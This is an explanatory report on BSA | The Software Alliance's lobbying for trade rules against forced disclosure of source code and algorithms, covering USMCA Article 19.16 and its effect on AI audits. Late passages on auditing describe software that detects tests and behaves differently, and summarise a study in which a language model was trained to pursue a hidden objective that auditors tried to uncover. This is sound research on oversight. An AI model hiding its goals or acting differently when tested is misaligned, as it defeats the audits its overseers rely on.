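# BSA | The Software Alliance and trade rules on source code and algorithms

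## What BSA is and what the trade rules say

BSA | The Software Alliance is the trade association of the business software industry. For years it has asked governments to include a rule in their trade agreements that bars them from requiring foreign companies to hand over the source code of their software, or the algorithms in that code, as a condition of selling in their markets. The United States, Mexico and Canada adopted such a source code clause in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020. The United States and Japan adopted a nearly identical one in a 2019 digital trade agreement. Critics argue that the clause also keeps governments from inspecting AI systems, and in October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for the clause in the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The three USMCA governments are still reviewing the agreement.

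BSA, which now signs its filings as the Business Software Alliance, was founded in 1988 and has its head office in Washington. In an August 2026 filing to European data protection authorities, BSA (2026) listed 46 members, including Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, Salesforce, IBM and the large AI model developers OpenAI and Cohere, but not Amazon, Apple, Google or Meta. Members also help govern BSA. When five companies joined in late 2025, BSA (2025) announced that the chief lawyers of four of them would sit on its board. BSA's *Form 990*, its US tax return, shows revenue of $29.3 million for the year to September 2024, including $16.2 million from dues and $10.2 million from settlements. Besides lobbying, BSA pursues companies that run unlicensed copies of software (about 3,200 such actions that year, according to the return), and it advertises this work on its *Membership* page as a benefit of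 joining. BSA also administers the Global Data Alliance, a coalition for the free movement of data across borders. The coalition extends well beyond companies that sell software. Its launch announcement, BSA's *Global Data Alliance Promotes Sound Data Policy* (2020), named American Express, Visa, AT&T, Panasonic and United Airlines among the members. In *Hearing Testimony regarding the USMCA Six-Year Review*, Whitlock (2025) spoke for both bodies and called the Global Data Alliance BSA's "sister initiative".

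### Why a trade agreement mentions source code

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write to make a program. Companies usually keep it to themselves and sell software in a compiled form, which a computer can run but a person can barely read. Having the source code makes it far easier to copy the product or search it for weaknesses.

Some countries demand access to source code before a foreign company may do business there. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission Fact Finding Investigation* notes that the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates US trade agreements, identified such demands in China as part of a broader problem of forced technology transfer. Source code is a trade matter because a country can abolish its tariffs on software and still make a company hand over its most valuable asset as a condition of entry.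 Trade negotiators have long written rules against such conditions. BSA's *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* (2025) puts the source code clause under the heading "No Forced Technology Transfer". CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), another technology association's survey of recent US bilateral deals, has a separate category for source code disclosure, alongside data flow restrictions and digital taxes.

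When the software is an AI system, the terms "algorithm" and "model weights" also matter. An algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. It is more abstract than code, since a bank could set out the same method for scoring loan applicants in English, a flowchart or a programming language. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. No programmer writes them, and they largely determine how the model behaves. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, even though the code that runs it may be fairly short.

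### Article 19.16 of the USMCA

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, part of Chapter 19 on digital trade, covers source code. Paragraph 1 applies to software that belongs to a company or individual from one of the other two countries. Each government promises not to make the transfer of that software's source code, or access to it, a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software in its territory. The promise also covers any algorithm expressed in the code. The official text is available in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023).

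The promise binds "Parties", which means governments, so private customers can still ask for what they like. If a bank insists on reading a supplier's code before signing a contract and the supplier agrees, neither breaches the clause.

Whether the clause protects software depends on who owns it. Mexico may not impose the condition on software that belongs to a US or Canadian company, but the article does not stop the United States from imposing it on a US company. The clause does not protect a German company either, at least for software it holds in Germany. This matters for AI because several of the largest developers are American. The clause restricts a Canadian regulator dealing with software that OpenAI or Microsoft owns in the United States, but not a US regulator dealing with the same software.

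"Transfer" means handing over a copy. "Access" is broader and includes letting an inspector read the code on the company's own machines without taking a copy. Paragraph 1 doesn't specify a recipient, so a government would breach it by ordering a company to show its code to the government, a local business partner or a private testing laboratory.

The article covers demands for source code and algorithms. Chapter 19 defines "algorithm" as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result, but does not define "source code". An algorithm is protected only as "expressed in that source code", which leaves some doubt about whether a plain-language description of the same method is protected. India and Britain later wrote an explicit rule on this point. Model weights, training data, test results and technical documentation do not appear in the article, and whether any of them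 could count as an "algorithm" is open to argument. The current review may take up the question. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, a guide for trade compliance staff, lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes.

The phrase "as a condition for" ties the ban to market access. The ban clearly applies if a health ministry refuses to approve an insulin pump for sale until the foreign manufacturer hands over the pump's source code. The clause extends to "products containing that software", so it covers a manufacturer that sells a pump and not a program. If a patient sues over a faulty pump and the judge orders the manufacturer to produce the code, that order has nothing to do with permission to sell. It is less clear whether the ban covers a standing duty, such as a law requiring every seller to open its code to an auditor once a year.

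Paragraph 2 preserves some official access that paragraph 1 would otherwise forbid. A regulatory body or judicial authority may require a company to "preserve and make available" source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding. Chapter 19 does not define "specific", and much of the later disagreement about AI audits is about what that word means. The authority must also have safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. A footnote adds that such disclosure does not harm the code's status as a trade secret. This matters to owners because trade secret law generally protects only information that its owner has kept secret. Although a court may make the demand, the paragraph names only "the regulatory body" as a recipient.

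### Limits elsewhere in the agreement

Article 19.2 excludes government procurement from the whole chapter. A government buying software for its own use may therefore make access to the code a term of the purchase, even if the seller is foreign. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, counts this among the chapter's flaws in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026). Article 19.2 also excludes information that a government, or someone acting on its behalf, holds or processes.

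Chapter 32 sets out a second group of limits, which are exceptions to the agreement as a whole. Article 32.1 draws on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO's treaty on services. It lets a government depart from the digital trade rules where necessary to protect public morals or public order, to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or to enforce other legitimate laws, including those on fraud, privacy and safety. The government may not use these exceptions to discriminate arbitrarily or to disguise a restriction on trade. "Necessary" is a demanding test, because in WTO cases on the same wording, adjudicators have asked whether the government could reasonably have achieved its aim with a measure that restricts trade less.

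Article 19.11, on cross-border data flows, has an exception for any "legitimate public policy objective", subject to similar conditions. Article 19.16 has no such exception, so a government that wants source code for a reason outside paragraph 2 has to fit that reason into the GATS list or rely on national security.

The security exception, Article 32.2, allows each government to apply measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The words "it considers" leave most of the judgment to the government that invokes the exception, which BSA itself describes as "self-judging".

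### Enforcement and effect in US law

Only governments can enforce Article 19.16. A government that believes another has broken it can request consultations under Chapter 31 and, if these fail, a panel. If the panel agrees and the two sides still cannot settle, the complaining government may suspend trade benefits of equivalent effect, for example by raising tariffs. A software company has to persuade its own government to bring a case, which helps explain why BSA directs so much of its effort at USTR.

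The clause has limited legal force inside the United States. Under section 102 of the U.S. Congress' *United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Implementation Act* (2020), federal law prevails over any USMCA provision that conflicts with it. Only the federal government may ask a court to set aside a state law because it conflicts with the agreement. Private parties cannot use the agreement in US courts, either to sue or to defend themselves.

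If Congress required every AI developer, foreign or domestic, to deposit its source code with a federal agency before release, a Canadian developer could not use Article 19.16 to escape that law in an American court. The law would remain valid, but Canada could still bring a case against the United States, because a country's own legislation does not excuse it from its obligations to other countries.

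### Four versions of the clause

Governments have drafted the clause in noticeably different ways. The table sets the USMCA article beside an earlier and two later ones.

| | Trans-Pacific Partnership, Art. 14.17 | USMCA, Art. 19.16 | US–Japan (2019), Art. 17 | India–UK (2025), Art. 12.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mass-market only, and none used for critical infrastructure | Any | Any | Any |
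| Algorithms | No mention | If expressed in source code | If expressed in source code | If embedded in source code; no other form |
| Forbidden demands | Conditions for import, distribution, sale or use | Same | Same | Any demand, unless an exception applies |
| Who may still demand code | Patent authorities, and courts in patent disputes; no general provision for regulators or courts | Regulators and courts, for a "specific" inquiry or case | Same | Regulators, courts, administrative tribunals and designated testing bodies; no "specific" |
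| Government procurement | Outside the chapter | Outside the chapter | Outside the agreement | Outside the chapter |

The United States negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement, with eleven other Pacific Rim countries and, according to *Cybersecurity Provisions in Trade Agreements* (2019), "ultimately abandoned" it. The TPP's source code article, reproduced in the Software Freedom Law Center's *TPP Article 14.17*, opens with almost the same prohibition as the USMCA. Its next paragraph limits the ban to mass-market software and products that contain it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A TPP government could therefore demand the code of a system built for a single customer, or of the software that controls a power grid. The article also allows source code terms in commercial contracts and does not affect patent-related requirements, including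 court orders in patent disputes. Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* points out that each country could also list existing or future measures to exempt from the source code rule.

The remaining eleven countries kept these limits in their successor agreement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership. Global Affairs Canada's *How to read the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* explains that the agreement incorporates the TPP text except for provisions it expressly suspends. The source code article is not one of those. Canada and Mexico are therefore bound by both versions. They have promised CPTPP members such as Japan and Australia not to demand the source code of mass-market software, and their promise to the United States and each other covers all software.

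The USMCA negotiators dropped both of the TPP's restrictions on the type of software covered and added algorithms, which made the prohibition considerably broader. They also added the paragraph on regulators and courts. The TPP article has only a narrower provision on patents, so a regulator in a TPP country who wants the code of a mass-market product for any other purpose has to argue either that the demand is not a condition of sale or that a general exception applies.

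The United States and Japan signed their agreement in October 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Trade and investment* (2020). Its Article 17 follows the USMCA almost word for word, but the exception no longer names the regulatory body as the only recipient of the code, so a court can clearly receive it too. The rest of the agreement differs more from the USMCA. The full text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (2019) includes the GATS exceptions, a security exception and a separate exception for financial supervision, but no procedure for settling disputes. Either country may leave on four months' notice. If Japan broke the source code clause, the United States could not bring the dispute before a panel under the agreement, and could only use diplomacy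 or withdraw.

The digital chapter of the agreement India and Britain signed in July 2025 (India's Department of Commerce, *Digital Trade*, 2025) omits the phrase "as a condition for". Neither government may require access to source code owned by the other country's companies, whether or not market access depends on it. On its face, this is the strictest prohibition of the four, although the chapter covers only measures by the central governments and bodies to which they have delegated power.

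The exceptions are correspondingly wide. Regulators, courts and administrative tribunals may demand code, and so may a "designated conformity assessment body", an organisation, often private, that tests whether products meet a standard. The demand must be "in furtherance of or ensuing" an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, but the inquiry need not be "specific". One footnote confirms that the exceptions extend to demands "designed to promote algorithmic accountability" during or after such an inquiry. Another resolves a doubt that the USMCA leaves about algorithms. The protection covers an algorithm only as embedded in source code, so a government may ask a company to explain the same algorithm in prose.

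## BSA's case for barring forced disclosure

BSA began defending the USMCA's digital chapter before the agreement took effect. According to BSA's *USITC Hearing* (2018), Joseph Whitlock, then the group's policy director, testified on the chapter's importance in November 2018 at the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that estimates the economic effects of trade agreements. BSA and its officials have since made four main arguments. They say that forced disclosure exposes companies to trade secret theft and makes their software less secure, and that trade rules against it give exporters certainty and still leave lawmakers free to regulate AI. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

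### Theft and forced technology transfer

Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy. A company that gives its source code to a foreign ministry can't take it back and may never learn who else has read it. If an official passes the code to a local competitor, the competitor saves years of work, and the company may have to sue in the courts of the country that demanded the code. Companies also find it hard to refuse on their own, because a rival may comply and take the market. A treaty avoids this problem by barring the government from making the demand.

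BSA treats forced disclosure as a trade barrier. When it welcomed the US–Japan agreement, BSA (2019) listed "forced disclosure of source code and algorithms" alongside data localization (requirements to store or process data inside a country) and customs duties on electronic transmissions.

The main evidence is the USTR finding on China that Brookings cites. USTR brought its case against China over forced technology transfer under Section 301, a US law that allows tariffs and other retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices. The case is still open, and USTR planned to begin the four-year review required by law in 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda*. USTR represents US exporters and isn't neutral, but its formal finding is stronger evidence than an industry's own complaint would be.

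China, however, is not a party to the USMCA or the US–Japan agreement. In its USMCA comments of 3 November 2025, BSA gave no example of Canada, Mexico or any other country forcing a company to disclose code. The only foreign measure it described in detail was SecNumCloud, a French cybersecurity certification scheme, where it objected to data localization, ownership restrictions and required immunity from foreign law. BSA may still have examples of forced disclosure. They would fit more naturally in the separate submission on foreign trade barriers that BSA (2025) had sent USTR four days earlier.

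*Tech groups* (Curi, 2018) quoted Whitlock as saying that the digital rules "in large part reflect current practices" in the three countries, so he did not present Canada or Mexico as offenders in 2018 either. It also reported that industry groups saw the chapter as a guard against future barriers.

The case for a source code clause between these countries therefore rests largely on precedent. In its 2019 statement, BSA called the US–Japan agreement "an important precedent" for later negotiations, including the WTO e-commerce talks, in which China takes part. BSA has kept to this strategy. Its *Safeguarding US Technology Leadership Via Digital and Economic Security Agreements* (2025) urged USTR to negotiate a further agreement with Japan, followed by agreements with Britain and other close allies. When the United States concluded an agreement with Malaysia in October 2025, BSA praised its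 source code protections and hoped the agreement would become a model for the region.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), argues that the precedent is already working, since countries have adopted limits on forced source code disclosure in agreements that did not involve the United States, such as the one between India and Britain. But the strategy protects exporters from the worst demands only if the countries making them eventually sign too. Agreement among governments that rarely ask for source code is weak evidence that those countries will.

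### Security

The security argument is that attackers can use source code to find weaknesses in a program, and that every extra copy is another one that could be stolen. BSA and other trade associations made this point to the White House in April 2024. Their letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Association Letter on Digital Trade* (2024), described the source code rule as protection against "malicious cyberactivity and theft". A later industry letter to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as *Coalition Letter Digital Trade USTR Greer*, added that protecting code and algorithms supports AI innovation.

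The risk is plausible, but it varies with the software and with how an inspector handles the code. Anyone can read the code of the Linux operating system, which runs much of the internet, so disclosure does not by itself make a program unsafe. Code that its owner never expected outsiders to read is probably at greater risk. An inspector who reads code on the company's own machines creates less risk than one who takes away a copy, though Article 19.16 covers both.

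BSA offered more specific evidence in an April 2026 submission on European AI rules (BSA 2026). It cited a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, that catalogued 38 ways of attacking the security of model weights. The report supports BSA's claim that hostile states and organised criminals want the weights of the most advanced models. It offers less evidence about source code, and BSA's submission cites no case of code or weights leaking from a regulator.

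### Predictability

Just after Congress approved the USMCA, BSA president Victoria Espinel said its source code clause makes business more predictable and spares companies from having to reveal trade secrets (Shah and Council, 2020, *USMCA Formalizes Free Flow of Data, Other Tech Issues*). She said the clause also benefits companies outside the software industry, since many of them now write software. A manufacturer that spends heavily on adapting a product for Mexico, for example, would want to know that the government will not later demand the code as a condition of selling it.

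Espinel overstated the benefit when she described it as "knowing that governments won't be able to force them to disclose" their source code, because regulators and courts can still demand code for a specific inquiry or case. The clause removes one kind of demand, which has some value to a company planning an investment. That value depends on how likely the demand was, and Whitlock's remark about current practices suggests that it was not very likely in North America.

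The International Trade Commission's 2019 report on the USMCA gives some independent support for the value of certainty, but mostly for articles other than the one on source code. According to *The Road to Ratification*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Commission considered the provisions on cross-border data flows (Article 19.11) and data localization (Article 19.12) the most important part of the digital chapter because they reduce policy uncertainty. Transport, financial services and construction would see the largest falls in trade costs. The Commission did mention source code and algorithms among the benefits to US digital services, in a passage that CCIA (2019) quoted with approval. But its finding on uncertainty, the one closest to Espinel's argument, concerns the data provisions.

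### Freedom to regulate AI

BSA also disputes the claim that digital trade rules prevent Congress from legislating on AI or privacy. At a hearing on the USMCA review on 5 December 2025, Whitlock called this one of seven "myths" about such rules. He said nothing in the USMCA restricts Congress from passing new AI rules, citing the many federal and state privacy laws that are already consistent with the rules on data and the agreement's "broad public policy exceptions".

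Both reasons fit the data articles better than the source code clause. A privacy law's compliance with Article 19.11 does not show whether a law on access to AI source code would comply with Article 19.16. The exception for a "legitimate public policy objective" is also part of Article 19.11, not Article 19.16. Whitlock's claim holds in American courts, but not against another government's challenge under the treaty.

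BSA's best evidence on this point is a statement by the US Department of Justice. In 2024 the department proposed limits on sales of Americans' sensitive data to China and other "countries of concern". Critics of the USMCA's data rules had argued that the rules conflicted with these limits. The department disagreed, citing the security exception in trade agreements, and BSA quoted its reasoning at length in its November 2025 comments. This is a considered legal view from a department with no obvious interest in defending software companies. But it concerns data and national security, and a regulator checking a hiring algorithm for racial bias would find it hard to invoke that exception.

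CCIA makes a similar but more cautious claim. It says no credible evidence has emerged that the rules would constrain "reasonable" changes to US law, which leaves room to argue about which AI laws are reasonable.

### What BSA now asks for

BSA's core request has hardly changed since 2019, but the list of what it says governments should not demand has grown. In 2019 it named source code and algorithms. In its November 2025 comments, BSA said the USMCA "must continue to prohibit" forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, or other trade secrets" as a condition of market access. Trade secrets can include a training method, a customer list or a chemical formula, none of which Article 19.16 mentions. The USMCA's investment chapter separately limits demands that foreign investors transfer technology or proprietary knowledge, and BSA may have been summarising the two rules together. But the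 USMCA has no general ban on demanding trade secrets from foreign sellers, so BSA's wording goes beyond continuing the existing rules.

BSA uses similar wording in two other documents. In a submission to the Australian government on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of US-led economic talks, it asked for a ban on forced transfer of technology, source code "or other proprietary information". When it announced its Digital Trade Agenda in April 2026, BSA (2026) called on governments to stop forcing companies to disclose "source code or proprietary technologies" in exchange for market access.

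BSA did not ask for protection of model weights in its November comments or December testimony, and the announcement of the 2026 agenda does not mention them. CCIA, by contrast, proposed an AI annex to the USMCA in comments dated 2 November 2025, under which the three governments would promise not to require disclosure of model weights "as a condition for marketing an AI application". The consumer group Public Citizen reviewed comments from nine industry groups, including BSA, and correctly attributed the request to CCIA in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky relied on that review in a letter to Greer but attributed the demand to "Big Tech lobbyists" in general (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026).

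BSA's broader wording could still have much the same effect. In its April 2026 submission to the European Commission, BSA described model weights as "core proprietary assets" that EU trade secrets law protects. If weights are trade secrets, a ban on forced disclosure of "other trade secrets" would cover them without naming them.

Whitlock's December testimony emphasized cross-border data, which was the explicit subject of six of his seven myths. He asked the government to preserve the digital trade rules as a whole, "particularly Articles 19.11 and 19.12", and never mentioned source code or Article 19.16. BSA had defended the source code clause a month earlier and included it in its agenda four months later, but the testimony suggests that BSA puts data flows first when time is short.

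### Source code under the EU's AI Act

BSA has also opposed access to source code in domestic AI law. When the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which applies to European and foreign developers alike, BSA objected in a 2023 position paper to giving authorities access to the code of AI systems. Its two main reasons, quoted by Newman (2024) in *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access*, were that access would demand "a very high level of technical understanding" of the particular system and would "jeopardize key trade secrets and intellectual property".

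Article 92 of the Act as passed allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission may request access to a model through application programming interfaces (APIs, which let outside programs send a model requests and receive its answers) or by other technical means, "including source code". Its 2026 draft of detailed rules for these evaluations listed model weights, hosting infrastructure and all the levels of access that a developer's own employees have.

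BSA asked the Commission to delete source code and third-party access to weights from the list. It said that access to source code could pass proprietary information to competitors and adds no value, but did not explain why an evaluator would learn nothing useful from it.

BSA argued that regulators increasingly expect developers to guard weights closely, so compelling a developer to share them works against that duty. It added that a person who has the weights can also retrain the model and put it to other uses, which goes well beyond assessing it. The EU's own code of practice for general-purpose models permits outside evaluators to test through an API, on the developer's premises or in secure hardware, and does not require companies to give them the weights. Finally, BSA used the precedent argument from its trade filings in reverse, warning that governments with weaker security or less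 respect for the rule of law would copy the EU's demand.

As alternatives, BSA proposed that evaluators use a controlled API that records what they do, test the model jointly with the developer, or run it in a secure environment where the developer keeps custody of the weights. BSA also wanted the Commission to talk to the developer before making a formal request and to limit access to what is necessary and proportionate. In a public statement the same day, BSA (2026) said it supported the AI Act but wanted the new rules to stay within the scope that legislators had agreed. Article 92 names source code but not weights, so that argument has some force for weights and much less for source code.

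BSA therefore objects to more than protectionist demands. Its submission does not accuse the Commission of favouring European companies, and its members include SAP, Siemens' software business and Dassault Systèmes. The power it opposed is also fairly close to what the USMCA preserves for regulators, which is access for a specific examination. BSA can consistently hold that a treaty should permit such access while opposing a regulator's use of it. Its reasons apply whatever a government's motives, since stolen code does the same damage either way. But governments should not assume from BSA's assurance that trade rules leave room for regulation that it will support inspection of source code in domestic law.

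The European Commission largely rejected BSA's requests. Its final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), still allow access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and access to "inspect and modify" a system's state. The Commission may also make a developer disable logging of its access, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. BSA had wanted to keep these logs so that developers could check how evaluators used their access. To address the risk of leaks, the rules require that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives and that outside experts commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The rules do not guarantee that weights will stay in the developer's custody.

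## The critics' case and whether the rules prevent AI audits

Critics of the source code clause argue that governments must be able to inspect software before it harms people, for example by rejecting job applicants because of their race, and that the clause either forbids such inspections or makes them legally risky. On 23 May 2023, fourteen civil rights and consumer groups, including the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Public Citizen, made this argument to President Biden in a letter published by the Center for Digital Democracy (2023). The United States was then negotiating the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, and the groups feared that "new secrecy rights over source code and algorithms" could thwart audits for racial bias. They did not know the exact wording because the talks were secret, and they asked the administration to publish it.

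Two months later Rethink Trade, a program of an anti-monopoly group in Washington, published a report on the same danger. In the announcement, American Economic Liberties Project's *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations* (2023), Rethink Trade argued that the rules industry wanted would thwart four safeguards from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: testing before deployment, independent evaluation, impact assessments and continuous monitoring. AI companies had just promised to allow outside testing, but Rethink Trade's research director, Daniel Rangel, said the government needed the power to compel testing in case the companies broke their promise.

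According to Public Citizen's *Statement for the Record* (2024), Eric Gottwald, trade specialist at the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, testified in 2024 that Congress did not have to choose between digital authoritarianism and an unregulated data market. Public Citizen added that employers increasingly use software to watch and manage workers, and that Congress needs room to set standards for such software.

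### Removal or redrafting

The critics disagree about the remedy. In November 2025, seventeen members of Congress asked USTR to eliminate Article 19.16 entirely. They were concerned about its effect on AI audits and on right-to-repair laws, which can require manufacturers to share diagnostic software and firmware. Six states had begun to adopt such laws. The members also called the clause redundant because WTO rules already protect trade secrets.

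In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (2024), an Oxford policy brief on Britain's agreements, Jones, Collins and colleagues also prefer removing the source code clause. They would rely on the trade secrets articles that many agreements already contain, rewritten to prohibit only access "contrary to honest commercial practices" and to exempt the regulation of AI. This would give companies less protection than they have now, because trade secret rules mostly restrict what people do with a secret once they have it, while the source code clause stops a government from demanding it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would leave companies to enforce their rights in foreign courts.

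Public Citizen wants trade rules that would guarantee access to code and algorithms for government agencies, congressional committees, academics, unions and other organisations.

Other critics would keep a narrower clause. In a letter published by Consumer Reports (2023), right-to-repair groups asked the Biden administration to leave the clause out of new agreements and modify it in the USMCA. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, wants the article to authorize preventative audits. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options in May 2026, the legal scholar Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran proposed letting labour and consumer regulators audit defined categories of software on a fixed schedule.

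The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology signed the May 2023 letter but do not oppose source code protection as such. In a February 2024 letter published by the ACLU (2024), they and several other groups supported a commitment against forced transfers, as long as its exceptions allowed enough transparency to guard against discrimination.

### Routine review and the word "specific"

Many of the audits critics want would take place before a product goes on sale. Article 19.16 allows a regulator to demand code for a "specific" investigation, inspection or examination. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, a legal analysis of source code clauses, interprets this as a power to enforce the law case by case, after the fact. The members of Congress take a similar view and conclude that the exception does not protect audit laws. Rahimian Bajgiran goes further and says regulators can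 act only after harm has occurred and someone has complained.

The treaty text does not support that last claim. It does not mention harm or complaints, and regulators routinely inspect products that nobody has complained about. An official who examines one named product before approving it is conducting a specific examination in the ordinary sense of the words. Rahimian Bajgiran also compares the article to a rule that would stop Health Canada from inspecting how companies make drugs, but the exception expressly covers inspections.

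The critics have a better argument from the structure of the article. Paragraph 1 bans governments from requiring disclosure as a condition of sale. If every pre-market review were a "specific examination", a government could demand code from every seller and the ban would achieve very little. A panel would probably try to avoid that result. Britain's agreement with Ukraine, like its later one with India, omits "specific", and Jones and colleagues think the Ukrainian text permits checks before sale. An agreement between other countries is weak evidence of what the USMCA governments meant, although they could adopt its wording.

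The most plausible reading is therefore that a regulator may demand the code of a particular product if it has a reason to, even before sale, but that a law demanding code from every seller would probably break the trade rules. Newer agreements have not ended the argument. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* criticises the exceptions in the 2026 India–EU text as "largely reactive".

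### Private auditors and researchers

The wording supports the critics on private auditors, since paragraph 2 mentions only regulators and courts. Irion points out that this leaves out academics, journalists and civil society groups. Governments would lose useful expertise if they could not involve such people. She notes that in the US investigation of Volkswagen's diesel cars, academics found the code responsible for the cheating.

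A regulator can still obtain the code and hire outside experts to read it in confidence. The article requires safeguards against unauthorized disclosure but does not require the regulator's own employees to do the work. It would be much harder to defend a law that made a company give its code directly to a commercial auditor or to a researcher with no official role.

Jones and colleagues suggest rewriting the exception to cover assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator. The UK–Ukraine text includes "designated conformity assessment bodies", but they find it inadequate because it does not define the term. A union that wanted to check scheduling software before an employer installed it would probably not qualify.

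### Weights, training data and testing interfaces

The critics' broadest claims concern what counts as source code. Jones and colleagues say computer scientists have no settled definition, so a panel might reasonably include training data and datasets. Irion argues that the term covers machine-generated code as well as human-written code. She concluded in an earlier study for German consumer organisations, *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (2021), that even a law requiring tests of a system's inputs and outputs would violate the clause the EU was proposing at the WTO. She reasoned that such tests use a system's interfaces (APIs), which are themselves written in source code.

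The argument that Article 19.16 covers API access confuses using a program with reading its code. The article bars governments from requiring access to source code, which ordinary use of a program does not provide. An auditor who submits a thousand job applications through an API sees the scores but not the instructions that produced them. The clause might apply if a government demanded the code that defines the interface. Jones and colleagues want future agreements to exclude APIs expressly, which would settle the matter with little burden on software companies.

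Training data is not source code in any usual sense, since it consists of examples rather than instructions. Model weights are harder to classify. They determine the calculations that turn a model's input into an output, so they could count as part of an algorithm. But Article 19.16 protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and developers normally store weights in separate files from the code that uses them. The article therefore probably does not protect weights, although no text rules it out.

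CCIA's request for a separate promise on weights fits this reading but does not prove it. Lobbyists often ask for express protection of something they think they already have, and CCIA also wanted the governments to confirm that the digital trade chapter applies to AI systems. The promise would matter in practice. Public Citizen argues in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* that independent auditors may need weights to find security flaws, check safety claims and detect discrimination or dangerous behaviour before it causes harm.

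### What auditors need to see

Auditors can often learn a great deal from a system's inputs and outputs alone, an approach called black-box testing. To test hiring software, for example, they can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity and compare the scores. With white-box access, auditors can also study a model's weights and internal calculations. They may also want training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results.

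Jones and colleagues take this classification from Stephen Casper and other researchers, who argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that black-box tests are not enough for a thorough audit. Jones and colleagues add that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public false confidence.

Output tests can fail, as they did with Volkswagen, whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Hiring software could in principle do something similar. Yet Irion herself says that not every audit needs source code, and that reading it can be useful in a targeted search for the cause of a known problem. The USMCA exception is also clearest for that kind of search.

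Samuel Marks and other researchers at the AI developer Anthropic ran a more direct test with a large language model in 2025. They trained it to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One failure is not much evidence, but the experiment supports the critics' view that auditors sometimes need more than outputs. It does less to support their objection to Article 19.16, because the article probably does not protect the weights and training data that the successful teams had.

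Under Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, authorities may see the source code of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. The industry association DigitalEurope (2025) has asked the EU to remove source code access provisions altogether.

### The general exceptions

A law that breaches Article 19.16 and falls outside paragraph 2 might still be allowed under the general exceptions. AEI, a Washington think tank, replied to the critics in *No, Debates Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, which relies on a "clear public policy exception" in the USMCA. But that exception is in the article on data flows, as the ACLU correctly notes in its letter, so a source code law would instead have to meet the GATS necessity test.

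Public Citizen, which opposes these agreements, counted 48 attempts to use such exceptions at the WTO and found that only two had succeeded. The count omits laws that nobody challenged because they were plainly justified, but the record is still discouraging for a legislature planning an AI law. Jones and colleagues quote three trade law scholars, Mitchell, Let and Tang, who advise regulators to demand code only in exceptional, high-risk situations. Irion agrees that a risk-based law has a better chance, but warns that the lack of international standards for auditing AI makes any defence less certain.

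Under the necessity test, a government will struggle to show that it needs the code if output tests would find the same discrimination, but it has a stronger case if it can show that those tests would miss it.

### A Canadian hiring law

Suppose a US company sells hiring software to Canadian employers, and Canada requires all such software to pass an inspection of its source code and model weights by an accredited private auditor before sale.

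The law would breach paragraph 1 by requiring access to the code, because an American company owns the software and Canada is making that access a condition of sale. It does not matter that the auditor is private or reads the code on the company's premises. The weights inspection would probably not breach the article.

Canada would then turn to paragraph 2, but the code goes to a private auditor rather than a regulatory body, and the inspection may not be "specific" because it applies to every product. Canada could reply that accredited auditors act for the regulator and that each inspection concerns one product. The first reply would be more convincing if the regulator appointed the auditors and received the code itself.

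If that failed, Canada could argue under the general exceptions that it needed the inspections to protect public order or enforce its laws against discrimination. The United States would answer that Canada could test the software with matched applications instead. Canada would probably lose unless it could show why such tests would not work for hiring software in general. The United States could eventually retaliate if Canada kept the law.

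If Canada required only output testing, the law would be much safer under Article 19.16. The auditor would submit applications and study the scores without seeing any code, so paragraph 1 would not apply and it would not matter that the auditor is private. The result would differ only under Irion's broad reading of APIs.

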